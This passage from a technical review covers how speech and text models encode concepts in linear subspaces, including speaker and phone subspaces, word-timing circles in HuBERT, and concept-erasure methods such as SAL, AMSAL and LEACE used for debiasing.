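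Some information about the speaker remained, since the probes were wrong 82 to 85 percent of the time, while random guessing among 40 equally common speakers would be wrong 97.5 percent of the time. Part of this information probably lies in the spread of each speaker's frames, which CPCA ignores. Liu and colleagues also tried subtracting each speaker's average from that speaker's frames, which likewise gives all speakers the same average. When they then rescaled the frames to give all speakers the same spread, the speaker error rose by a further 3 to 7 points.

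A practical system also has to handle speakers it has never heard. To test this, Liu and colleagues estimated the speaker directions from 251 other people, with 25 minutes of speech each, and chose how many to remove by the ABX error on the original 40 speakers. They removed 57 directions from the larger CPC model, 36 from the smaller one and 30 from APC. The speaker error on the 40 new speakers rose to between 65 and 69 percent, so the probes still identified the right person about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this as little remaining speaker information, but that seems to understate what remains, since the probes had only one frame to go on.

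The improvement in phone discrimination did extend to a further 40 speakers. The ABX error fell from 4.2 to 4.0 percent in the larger CPC model, from 7.5 to 6.4 percent in the smaller one and from 9.5 to 9.0 percent in APC. Subtracting the average of each recording worked slightly better for APC, at 8.7 percent, but worse for both CPC models. It also requires the complete recording, whereas a system can store the speaker directions in advance and apply them to live audio.

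With the larger CPC model, removing more than about 50 directions raised the speaker error only slowly and began to make the ABX error worse. The later components apparently reflected peculiarities of the 251 training speakers.

### A score for how far two subspaces overlap

A table of cosines is hard to summarise, and it gives equal weight to a direction that carries half of the variation and one that carries a hundredth. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the table with a single score, the *cumulative residual variance* (CRV), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. They compute the CRV of the phones with respect to the speakers as follows.

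1. Remove the leading speaker direction from the phone averages and note what share of the variance between those averages is left.
2. Do the same with the next speaker direction, and continue until none is left.
3. Plot the remaining phone variance against the share of speaker variance removed so far, and take the area under the curve.

A score of 1 means that removing the speaker directions has no effect on the phone averages. Suppose that 80 percent of the phone variance lies along one axis and 20 percent along a second, while 90 percent of the speaker variance lies along the second axis and 10 percent along a third. Removing the leading speaker direction first deletes 20 percent of the phone variance, so the score is 0.8. If only 10 percent of the speaker variance lay along the shared axis and 90 percent along the third, the loss would come at the end of the curve and the score would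 be 0.98, even though the cosines are the same in both cases.

Mohamed and colleagues applied the score to every layer of six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, two versions of WavLM and the larger CPC model. In all six, the phone and speaker subspaces were close to perpendicular. In a CPC model with random weights, however, the first two speaker directions were strongly aligned with the first two phone directions. Both CPC models have the same number of dimensions, so comparing them gives evidence that was missing from the cosines. Training does not fully explain the high scores, because an untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, though lower than the trained models.

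They then tested whether CRV predicts how well a linear probe recognises phones by ranking each model's layers by CRV and by phone accuracy. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was between 0.54 and 0.78 in the five Transformer models and 1.0 in CPC, which has far fewer layers to rank. Speaker accuracy showed no such relation to the CRV of the speakers with respect to the phones within any single model.

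The same score gave a much stronger correlation when computed by removing the phone directions from the phone averages themselves. It then measures how evenly the averages are spread. The score is 0.45 if they vary equally along ten directions, because the variance falls in ten equal steps, and 0 if they all lie on one line, because the first step removes all of it. The correlation with phone accuracy was 0.94 over all models and layers, and between 0.69 and 0.9 within each trained model. A plausible reason is that evenly spread averages leave every phone some distance from all the others, whereas phones along one line are close to their neighbours.

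The evenness of the individual frames tracked accuracy much less closely. It was low in every model, and among the single models it rose with phone accuracy only in HuBERT and WavLM, where it fell as speaker accuracy rose. The correlations across layers do not show that perpendicular subspaces make phones easier to recognise, because something else that changes from layer to layer could improve both the geometry and the accuracy.

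### Tones, and what correlation does to an average

All of these models were trained on English. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) took four wav2vec 2.0 models, trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and tested each on all four languages and Thai. They ran the same CPCA procedure on phones and speakers, and the two subspaces were largely perpendicular for every combination of model and test language. The training language made no consistent difference to the angle between the subspaces, but from about the middle layers onwards, probes for phones and tones were somewhat more accurate when the model had been trained on the test language.

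In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, the pitch pattern of a syllable helps determine which word it is. Tones are therefore a harder case than phones, because a model has to distinguish a high tone from a naturally high voice. If independent properties end up in perpendicular subspaces, tones should be perpendicular to speakers and to phones. Gubian and colleagues found that they largely were, but less so than phones and speakers were to each other. The scores for tone and speaker also differed less clearly from the untrained model's, and the two were most nearly perpendicular when the model was trained on the tonal language used in the test.

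For tones and phones, the result depended mostly on the test language. The subspaces were closest to perpendicular in Mandarin, followed by Vietnamese and then Thai. Gubian and colleagues suspected that tones and phones are more independent in some of these languages than in others. On one analysis of Vietnamese, for example, two tones occur only in syllables that end in certain consonants. The researchers measured the dependence by *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 when one label gives no information about the other and 1 when it fully determines the other.

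| Test language | Dependence at the start of the syllable | In the middle | At the end | Tone and phone subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.002 | closest to perpendicular |
| Vietnamese | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.134 | in between |
| Thai | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.179 | furthest from perpendicular |

The three languages rank in the same order in every column, as their hypothesis predicts. They call the evidence far from conclusive. With only three languages, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

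Averaging could also produce this order even if wav2vec 2.0 represents the three languages in the same way. Suppose a model encodes tone as +1 or −1 along one axis and vowel as +1 or −1 along a perpendicular axis. If each tone occurs equally often with both vowels, the tone averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the vowel averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). If instead three-quarters of the high-tone syllables have one vowel and three-quarters of the low-tone syllables have the other, the tone averages become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the vowel averages become (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The angle between the two directions shrinks from 90 to 37 degrees, although only the mixture of syllables in the test data has changed. The same reasoning would explain why the test language mattered so much more than the training language.

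### Perpendicular to the phones, yet full of phone information

In their comparison of estimators, Naowarat and colleagues object that this line of work never examined what the subspaces contain. None of the three studies trained probes inside a phone or speaker subspace. The only subspace they deleted before testing the rest was the speaker subspace, so it was unknown how deleting the phone subspace would affect speaker information. The speaker errors that Liu and colleagues report after removal effectively measure leakage, but the study did not measure purity.

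The weak point of CPCA is that the subspace it finds for one concept can also contain information about another. Naowarat and colleagues used CPCA to estimate a speaker subspace in HuBERT from 40 speakers. A phone probe trained inside this subspace had an error of 38.7 percent, compared with 12.2 percent on the full vectors and 92.2 percent for a constant guess. A probe trained on 40 random directions had an error of 42.3 percent, so the speaker subspace contains slightly more phone information than a random subspace of the same size. Still, deleting the speaker subspace raised the phone error only from 12.2 to 12.5 percent, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues had found in CPC and APC.

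The two kinds of measure disagree because CRV measures variance, while a probe can use any difference that is large relative to the scatter around it. If the phone averages differ very little along the speaker directions, CRV shows almost no overlap, but a probe can still tell the phones apart if the frames of each phone scatter even less along some combination of those directions. LDA and LEACE, which correct for the scatter, gave much purer speaker subspaces. The perpendicular averages are therefore good evidence that one can delete the voice without losing the phones, but not that the deleted part contains only the voice.

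Averaging frames by phone also loses the order of the sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that each frame encodes the previous, current and next phones in three mutually perpendicular subspaces. Averaging all the frames of "a" averages out the differences between their neighbours, so CPCA on phone labels would miss this structure. To find how a model represents time, CPCA needs classes that distinguish positions in time.

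### One turn per word

The most detailed work on time in speech models grew out of neuroscience. Zhang, Leonard and colleagues recorded from the surface of the brain while people listened to short news stories, and published the results in *Neuron* in January 2026. The Transmitter reports that activity in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, stretched with the length of a word and tracked how much of it had elapsed. According to PsyPost's *How the brain transforms continuous sound into distinct words*, the activity went through the same complete cycle for a short word like "cat" as for a long one like "hippopotamus". In a report from his university, UCSF (2025), Leonard describes the end of the cycle as "a kind of reboot" before the next word.

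The cycle seems to depend on knowing the language. Scientific American reports that the dips in activity marking word boundaries were weaker and less regular when people listened to foreign speech. Bilingual people had the native pattern in both languages, and adults learning English came closer to it as their English improved.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar cycle in HuBERT. When they averaged words of equal length and projected the averages onto two dimensions, the path was close to a circle in both the brain and the model. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) reproduced the HuBERT result and looked for the circle in nine more trained models.

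Their method is a form of CPCA in which each class is a combination of word length and position, such as the fourth frame of all words that last twelve frames. Words of 100 to 700 milliseconds at 50 frames per second give 620 possible classes. Each class average mixes many different words, so differences in sound and voice largely cancel and the position in the word remains. PCA then finds the two directions along which these averages vary most. In the trained models, those two directions accounted for 54 to 79 percent of the variance.

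Naowarat and colleagues measured how regular the circle is by comparing the angle at each frame with the proportion of the word that had elapsed. On a perfect circle at constant speed, a frame halfway through the word would be halfway around. In HuBERT, a straight line through the origin fitted this relation with an R² of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit. Long and short words traced circles of different sizes but reached the same angle at the same proportion of the word. Naowarat and colleagues note that some spirals would also score well on this measure.

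All ten trained models had at least one layer with an R² near 1, where the representations went around the circle roughly once per word. The same pattern appeared in models trained to fill in hidden audio, to transcribe speech, and to compress or reconstruct it, and both in models with access to the whole recording and in those with access only to the audio so far. The models also mark the position of a frame in different ways, and the two VibeVoice models do not mark it at all, so position markers cannot explain the circle.

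Among the controls, plain acoustic features and the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, with random weights showed no circle, but HuBERT with random weights did. Its circle was flatter and less regular than those in the trained models, and it went slightly beyond a full turn, whereas theirs stopped slightly short of one. Stopping short is the better result, because the last frame of a word is not the first frame of the next. But these are differences of degree, and the averages alone were not enough to determine whether the trained HuBERT had learned something about words.

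### Finding the boundaries of single words

Naowarat and colleagues therefore tried to find word boundaries in continuous speech by tracking the rotation, using a three-step method they call Rotary Segmentation.

1. Project every frame of a recording onto the two timing dimensions.
2. Measure the angle between each frame and the first frame of the recording. The angle grows to 180 degrees and shrinks again as the path comes full circle.
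3. Mark a word boundary at each low point of this angle, but skip low points that stay above a threshold, because there the path has only changed direction without completing a turn.

The angle in the circle plots is measured around a separate centre for each word length. In segmentation, a word's length is unknown until its boundaries are found, so here all frames share one centre.

They estimated the two dimensions with either CPCA or LEACE. The LEACE version uses the position in the word as the label and ignores word length. Their baseline was an earlier method that marks a boundary where neighbouring frames differ most. A predicted boundary counted as correct if it fell within 20 milliseconds of a true one. The F-scores below combine the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. A word counts as correct only if both of its ends are correct.

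| HuBERT weights | Method | Boundaries, test set | Boundaries, development set | Whole words, development set | Surplus of boundaries, development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained | difference between neighbouring frames | 43.9% | 43.9% | 17.0% | −3.3% |
| trained | rotation, CPCA | 48.0% | 49.1% | 20.5% | −12.9% |
| trained | rotation, LEACE | 64.3% | 66.0% | 42.3% | −4.6% |
| random | rotation, CPCA | – | 12.8% | 1.1% | −54.0% |
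| random | rotation, LEACE | – | 16.5% | 1.8% | −32.5% |

The comparison with the baseline is not quite even. The rotation method needed ten hours of speech with known word boundaries to find the timing dimensions, while the baseline uses no such labels to find its signal. But the baseline can use all 768 numbers in each vector, and the rotation method uses only two. The untrained HuBERT is the fairer control because it was tested using the same labelled speech. It failed almost completely, so the labels alone cannot explain the result.

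LEACE does much better than CPCA on single frames because only LEACE corrects for correlations in the variation unrelated to timing, which CPCA discards. A single frame contains all of this variation. Averaging mostly cancels it, so the choice of estimator hardly matters for the averages. In the earlier example with two numbers, the same correction raised accuracy from 76 to 84 percent.

Most words in running English have one syllable, so a method that tracked syllables could score well without tracking words. Using the true syllable boundaries as guesses for word boundaries gives an F-score of 85.5 percent on the development set, higher than any of the methods. But this produces 34 percent too many boundaries, while the LEACE version produces 5 percent too few. On words with several syllables, the LEACE version has clearly better F-scores than the syllable boundaries and splits far fewer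 words, so the cycle it follows is longer than a syllable.

The same two dimensions still contain traces of syllables. Without the threshold in the third step, the LEACE version produced 29 percent too many boundaries, and its F-score fell to 58.6 percent. In the few words that Naowarat and colleagues plotted, the path in the CPCA plane made a small loop for each syllable inside the larger loop for the word. In the LEACE plane, the path sometimes moved backward between syllables, the kind of false ending that the threshold filters out.

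### When the circle exists only in the average

The untrained HuBERT shows that an average can have a clear shape even when hardly any single word does. Suppose that progress through a word moves the vectors around a circle of radius 1, while everything else about the word adds scatter with a standard deviation of 10. The scatter hides the circle in any one word, but averaging 10,000 independent words reduces the scatter to 0.1, and the circle looks almost perfect. A plot of averages therefore shows that the vectors contain a timing signal, but not that the signal is strong enough to follow in a single word.

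The signal may also come from something simpler than words. For example, suppose a vector held only two numbers, the loudness of the current frame and the loudness a moment earlier. During a one-syllable word, both numbers would rise and fall, the second slightly later than the first, so the vector would trace a loop. Most English words in running speech have one syllable, so the average word would also trace one loop. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that the random weights of an untrained HuBERT might mix the sound in a similar way.

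They recommend testing any shape found in averages on individual examples, but so far they have done this only for HuBERT. The circles in the other nine trained models have been shown only in averages. The segmentation shows that HuBERT's vectors contain the timing information, but not that its later layers use it.

The circle differs in kind from the phone and speaker subspaces. It lies in two dimensions, but the frames are ordered along a curve rather than a straight line, much like the position curves in XLM-R. GPT-2's position embeddings also form a helix. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that rotation may be a general way for neural networks to track time, with the faster syllable cycle nested inside the word cycle. So far, the evidence for nested cycles in speech comes from plots of a few words.

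## Covariance with the labels: removing gender and other attributes from text

The covariance method (COV) finds the same subspace as centred CPCA, but researchers have used it almost entirely for removal. Its best-known version is spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL deletes the directions in a set of text vectors that covary most with a protected attribute, such as the author's gender or race. A classifier for the main task, such as predicting a profession, then uses the resulting vectors.

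### Ranking directions by covariance

SAL starts from C, the covariance between the vectors and the one-hot labels. If **a** is a direction in the representation space and **b** is a set of weights on the labels, then aᵀCb is the covariance between the vector's component along **a** and the weighted label. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the unit-length **a** and **b** with the largest covariance, then repeats the search with each new **a** and **b** orthogonal to the earlier ones. The covariance of each pair is its *singular value*.

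SAL puts the first k directions into the columns of a matrix U and replaces each vector x with x − UUᵀx. This takes one pass over the data and one decomposition, with no classifier to train. SAL keeps the weak directions, which most applications of SVD throw away, and these are the "gold" of the paper's title.

k can be at most the number of non-zero singular values. To remove fewer directions, Shao and colleagues stop at the first k for which the largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a chosen factor. Stopping early preserves more of the vector but leaves some covariance with the labels, so a linear probe can still do better than a constant guess.

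SAL uses an orthogonal projection, so it generally changes the vectors more than complete removal requires. In the example with two numbers, the average squared change was 3 for COV and 2 for LEACE.

### Two directions for a concept that needs one

The first test used GloVe embeddings of words that lean towards "he" or "she", chosen as in the INLP study. After SAL removed its first direction, a linear classifier still separated the two classes perfectly. Removing two directions reduced accuracy to 50.2 percent. The need for a second direction is odd, because two classes have only one difference between their averages.

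The probable reason is that Shao and colleagues assume the vectors have a mean of zero, but their formula for computing C from a sample does not subtract the mean. If the vectors are not centred, the columns of C are multiples of the class averages, and the leading direction mostly reflects what the classes have in common.

The four biographies from the first section show the effect. The class averages are (3, 2) for the women and (1, 2) for the men. Without centring, SAL's first direction is about (0.75, 0.66), which is close to the direction of the overall mean, (2, 2). Removing it leaves one number per biography, −0.57 and −0.40 for the women and 0.75 and 0.93 for the men, so gender is still perfectly separable. With centring, SAL would instead remove the first axis, which would remove the gender information.

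*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that removing one direction is enough. Its *mean projection* method subtracts one class average from the other and projects out the difference, as centred SAL does when there are two classes. On GloVe words chosen in the same way, a single projection lowered accuracy to 50.6 percent, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level.

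### One mean projection against 35 rounds of INLP

INLP normally ran for 35 rounds on these word vectors, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the full run with one mean projection. The last three rows of the table give scores on the word embedding association test (WEAT), which measures whether stereotypically male or female words lie closer to names of that gender. A score of zero means no association.

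| Test on GloVe vectors | 35 rounds of INLP | One mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a nonlinear gender classifier | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbours replaced, random words (of 120) | 43 | 8 |
| Neighbours replaced, given names (of 66) | 56 | 24 |
| WEAT, word set 6 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT, word set 7 | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| WEAT, word set 8 | −0.310 | 0.110 |

The mean projection disturbs word neighbourhoods much less than INLP does. But INLP has better WEAT scores on two of the three word sets, and on the third it reverses the stereotype. This could mean that INLP's extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender that a single projection misses.

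To check, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, and repeated this 500 times. On average, the result equalled INLP's on set 6, was slightly worse on set 7 and was close to zero on set 8. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose to 0.478 on average, close to INLP's 0.489. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to improve these scores by reducing the number of dimensions, whatever those dimensions represent. Random projections alone slightly worsened most WEAT scores, so the targeted projection has to come first. WEAT is also fragile because each set has only a few words.

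A single projection was not enough for the biographies, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate gender direction for each of the 28 professions. With BERT vectors, projecting out these directions reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men by 52 percent, compared with 64 percent for up to 300 rounds of INLP. Profession accuracy was about the same, at 75.2 percent with mean projection and 74.7 percent with INLP. With FastText word vectors, mean projection did slightly better on both measures.

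Averages are also sensitive to outliers. Suppose four women score 0, 0, 0 and 4 after a projection, and four men all score 1. Both averages are 1, so a logistic regression trained to the optimum makes the same prediction for everyone. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight people correctly. The projection therefore fails to guard gender by Ravfogel and colleagues' definition of linear guarding, which is based on accuracy, even though it satisfies the theorem in *LEACE*, which concerns expected loss.

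Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a version that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a central point that a few outliers cannot move far. They did not test it because the median is too slow to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions. The method's guarantee is also weak in that many dimensions. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, it guarantees only that the best linear classifier will get at least 25 words wrong.

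### What SAL costs the main task

Shao and colleagues compared SAL with INLP on the sentiment and profession tasks from the INLP study. For the tweets, the attribute is the author's race, inferred in the dataset from the author's neighbourhood. The table gives the share of positive tweets that came from Black authors, and the negative tweets have the reverse split. SAL removed two directions in each case.

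| Data | Task accuracy before | After INLP | After SAL | Gap before | After INLP | After SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 50% share | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Tweets, 70% share | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tweets, 80% share | 72% | 52% | 72% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Biographies, FastText | 75% | 71% | 76% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Biographies, BERT | 80% | 69% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

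INLP's sentiment classifier is barely better than chance, and a classifier that guesses treats both groups alike, so the gap of 0.01 is not a success. On the biographies, INLP narrows the gap more, but SAL keeps more of the accuracy.

The BERT result may be less reliable than it appears in the table. When the same researchers later fitted SAL to 30,000 biographies with the correct gender labels, the gap fell only from 0.20 to 0.18. In their 2025 work with Llama 3.1 on English biographies, it fell only from 0.137 to 0.130.

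SAL's clearest advantages are that it is fast and needs few labels. On one processor, it took less than 0.4 seconds to compute each projection, while INLP took between 50 seconds and 100 minutes. Shao and colleagues also trained the sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but used the race labels of only 5,000 to fit the removal. SAL kept sentiment accuracy between 71 and 76 percent, with gaps close to those in the table, while INLP's accuracy fell to between 57 and 59 percent. This is probably because averages over a few thousand tweets are fairly precise, whereas a classifier can fit accidental patterns in a small sample, and INLP deletes a direction for each classifier it trains.

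Like INLP, SAL works best when the task classifier is retrained afterwards. When retraining is impossible, Shao and colleagues suggest removing only a fraction of the component. Accuracy at predicting profession then falls more gradually with SAL than with INLP, but anyone who knows the projection may be able to undo the partial removal.

### Squares and products: the kernel version

Nonlinear classifiers could still predict the gender of the GloVe words even after SAL removed 30 directions. Such classifiers can separate classes that have the same average. For example, if one class has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3, both averages are 0, but the average squares are 1 and 9. Adding the square as an extra feature therefore gives a nonzero covariance with the label.

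The kernel version, kSAL, does this for many features at once. Listing every square and product would produce very long vectors, so kSAL instead uses a *kernel*, a function that computes the dot product of two extended vectors directly from the original ones. For squares and products, the kernel is (1 + x·x′)². kSAL fills one table with the kernel values for every pair of texts and another with the similarities between their labels. The leading eigenvectors of the product of the two tables give the directions to remove.

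With two directions removed, kSAL lowered the accuracy of the matching nonlinear classifiers on GloVe to between 44.5 and 50.2 percent. Results were weaker on the main tasks, where the kernel for squares and products reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13 on the tweets and from 0.33 to 0.25 on the biographies, with no loss of accuracy. A second kernel, which measures similarity by distance, widened the gap on the biographies from 0.23 to 0.31. The tables grow with the square of the number of texts, so Shao and colleagues limited training to 15,000 examples, which took about five hours. kSAL protects only against the kind of nonlinearity its kernel represents.

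### When nobody knows which label belongs to which text

Researchers often can't link a protected attribute to individual texts because of laws and privacy rules, but they may know the attribute's distribution in the population. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) extends SAL to this case with an algorithm called AMSAL.

1. Assign the labels to the texts at random.
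2. Compute the covariance under this assignment and take its SVD.
3. Reassign the labels so that texts and labels agree as closely as possible along the leading directions, while the number of texts per label stays near its known share.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then remove the leading directions as in SAL.

The true assignment should produce larger singular values than a random one. This works if the attribute is the most obvious division in the data. On the GloVe words, AMSAL recovered every label. On the BERT biographies, it got 85 percent right, and the gap fell only from 0.20 to 0.18, the same drop as with the true labels. With FastText vectors, it got about 55 percent right, and the gap fell to 0.17, compared with 0.12 for SAL with the true labels.

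On CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, AMSAL lowered BERT's gender score from 57.3 to 54.2 percent, where 50 is ideal. The scores for race and religion got slightly worse, even with the true labels, so the assignment step did not cause this.

AMSAL can fail when two attributes split the data in the same proportions, as race and sentiment did in the tweets. Both split the data in half, and the method has no information about which one to remove. Its assignments agreed with sentiment about 75 percent of the time but with race less than 60 percent of the time. It therefore removed sentiment, and accuracy on the main task fell from 77 to 52 percent while the racial gap grew from 0.14 to 0.17. Shao and colleagues report that the problem eases when 80 percent of the tweets are positive, because the two splits then differ in size. But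 macro F1 with AMSAL on that data was still 0.49, compared with 0.66 for the original classifier and 0.44 for always giving the same answer. They recommend checking whether the recovered labels match the main task before relying on the result.

### Several languages and no labels at all

Pooling data across languages can also leave covariance with the labels within each language. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (1, 0) in English and by (0, 1) in Russian. In an equal mixture, they differ by (½, ½). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (½, −½) in English and (−½, ½) in Russian, so a probe for the groups still works in either language.

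*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by applying SAL in turn to different combinations of languages. One test used posts from the programming site Stack Overflow in English, Portuguese and Russian. The task was to predict whether readers found a post helpful, and the attribute to be removed was the author's reputation on the site. With multilingual BERT, removing the single pooled direction left the gaps almost unchanged, at 0.107, 0.154 and 0.177. Applying SAL repeatedly reduced them to 0.012, 0.006 and 0.033, but ordinary SAL on each language separately did about as well.

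Task accuracy fell from 78 to 59 percent in Portuguese and from 70 to 58 percent in Russian. Authors earn their reputation largely through helpful posts, so the average vectors of the two groups also differ in helpfulness, and removing that difference removes information the task needs.

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace each text's label with a vector for its author's self-description. SAL can use these vectors because covariance does not require categories. In answers from four question-and-answer sites, the researchers removed the 50 directions that covaried most with these self-descriptions, then measured the gaps for five attributes, including country, gender and reputation. The results are averages over BERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, another open language model.

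Using the profiles reduced the gap more than using the true labels in 13 of 20 comparisons, and by the same amount in two. For country on Stack Overflow, the gap fell from 0.115 to 0.020 with profiles and to 0.034 with labels. Removing 50 random directions left it at 0.108, so the number of directions alone does not explain the improvement. But the label version removed far fewer directions and usually lowered accuracy by about one point or less, compared with one to four points for the profiles. People also write about their interests in their profiles, so some of the 50 directions probably concern the topic of an answer more than who wrote it.

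Speech researchers have mostly chosen other linear methods. Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, split speech vectors into speaker-dependent and speaker-independent parts, and used the speaker-independent part to convert one voice into another. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed gender from speech recognisers with LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues applied COV to speech, estimating phone and speaker subspaces in HuBERT, but they did so to compare estimators rather than to build a system that hides the speaker.

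## LEACE: erasing a concept with the smallest change

COV deletes the right directions but changes the vectors more than necessary, whereas LEACE deletes the same directions with the smallest possible change. Belrose and colleagues prove one theorem that gives the exact condition under which no linear classifier can detect a concept, and another that identifies the smallest change that meets this condition. Researchers have since used LEACE to test which properties language models rely on, to locate concepts in their representations, and to clean text embeddings before clustering or search.

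### Why equal averages defeat every linear classifier

Vectors *linearly guard* a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the vectors have zero covariance with the labels, or equivalently when every class has the same average vector. The theorem holds for all convex losses, including those used in logistic regression and least squares.

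With a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. For example, if a classifier gives two women scores of 1 and 3, its average loss on them is at least as high as its loss on one woman with a score of 2. The same holds for a whole class, and a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector. Its expected loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if everyone had the average vector of their class. If all the classes have the same average vector, everyone would then get the same score, so the classifier can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

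The converse also holds. A logistic regression with all its weights at zero can predict the overall share pₖ of each class k for every input. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights for class k is then pₖ(μ − μₖ). If μₖ differs from μ, this gradient is nonzero, and some small change in the weights brings the loss below that of the constant guess. So if no linear classifier beats the constant guess, all the class averages must be equal.

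The theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy, as the earlier example with one outlying score showed. It also concerns averages over the whole dataset. After erasure, any linear score has the same average for women as for men, but its average may still differ between female and male nurses.

### Whiten, project, undo the whitening

Many linear transformations make the class averages equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE uses three steps to find the transformation with the smallest average squared change to the vectors.

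1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the vectors.
2. Find the directions in the whitened space that covary with the labels, and remove them with an orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally common inputs. The first number in each input is 1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first number plus the label, which is also 1 or −1. The table shows each input at each of the three steps.

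| Original vector | Label | After whitening | After projection | After undoing the whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

In the whitened space, the covariance with the label points along (−0.45, 0.89), and each vector's component in that direction equals its label. Removing this component moves the inputs with opposite labels to the same point.

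The best orthogonal projection sets the second number to 0, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first, much as it replaced x₁ with x₂ in the example of two Gaussian clouds, with an average squared change of 1.

No linear eraser makes a smaller average squared change than LEACE. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, with the axes chosen so that only the first few covary with the labels. A linear eraser has to set the weights on those few to zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change in an original coordinate is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. That sum is smallest when all the other weights stay the same, as they do in LEACE.

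This argument applies to each coordinate separately, so the answer does not depend on how a distance measure weights the coordinates. LEACE makes the smallest change in both Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the vectors normally vary little.

The method needs only averages and covariances, which a program can update as it reads the data, without storing the vectors. It also works for a numerical concept, such as a person's age, but the guarantee then covers only predictors that minimise squared error.

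### When the user knows the labels

LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it can then process unlabeled text. When the label of every input is known, a variant called *oracle LEACE* can make a smaller change. It predicts each vector from its label by least squares, subtracts the prediction, and adds back the overall mean. For a concept with separate classes, this prediction is the class mean, so oracle LEACE subtracts the mean of the input's class and adds the overall mean. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted each speaker's mean from that speaker's frames.

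In the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds, the average squared change is 1 for oracle LEACE and 2 for ordinary LEACE. Ordinary LEACE has to estimate the label from x₁ − x₂, which equals the label plus noise, and it deletes the noise too.

### Gender in BERT's biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies with BERT's last-layer vectors. LEACE removed a single dimension and reduced the accuracy of gender probes to that of a constant guess. RLACE reduced accuracy almost as far with a similarly small change, but took about a hundred times as long. INLP did not reduce accuracy this far with a small change.

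They then measured how well a classifier predicted professions, and how far its true positive rates differed between women and men.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The second row apparently comes from a classifier trained before the erasure. In that row, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell from 0.867 to 0.392, so errors depend less on whether men or women usually do the job.

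Refitting the classifier recovered less than one point of accuracy but undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. The erased vectors still guarded gender, so the classifier must have used gender differences that remain within professions. Someone who releases erased vectors for others to train on should expect results like those in the third row, not the second.

### Part of speech, one layer at a time

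LEACE also makes amnesic probing more precise, because it deletes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, deleting 18 coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time and letting the remaining layers run as usual. LEACE deleted 17 of the 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360. After INLP, a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

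Erasing part of speech with LEACE changed BERT's word predictions only mildly when done before layer 8 and worsened them most at layer 11, whereas erasing it with INLP worsened them most at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that part of speech affects BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11, although probes predict it best from earlier layers.

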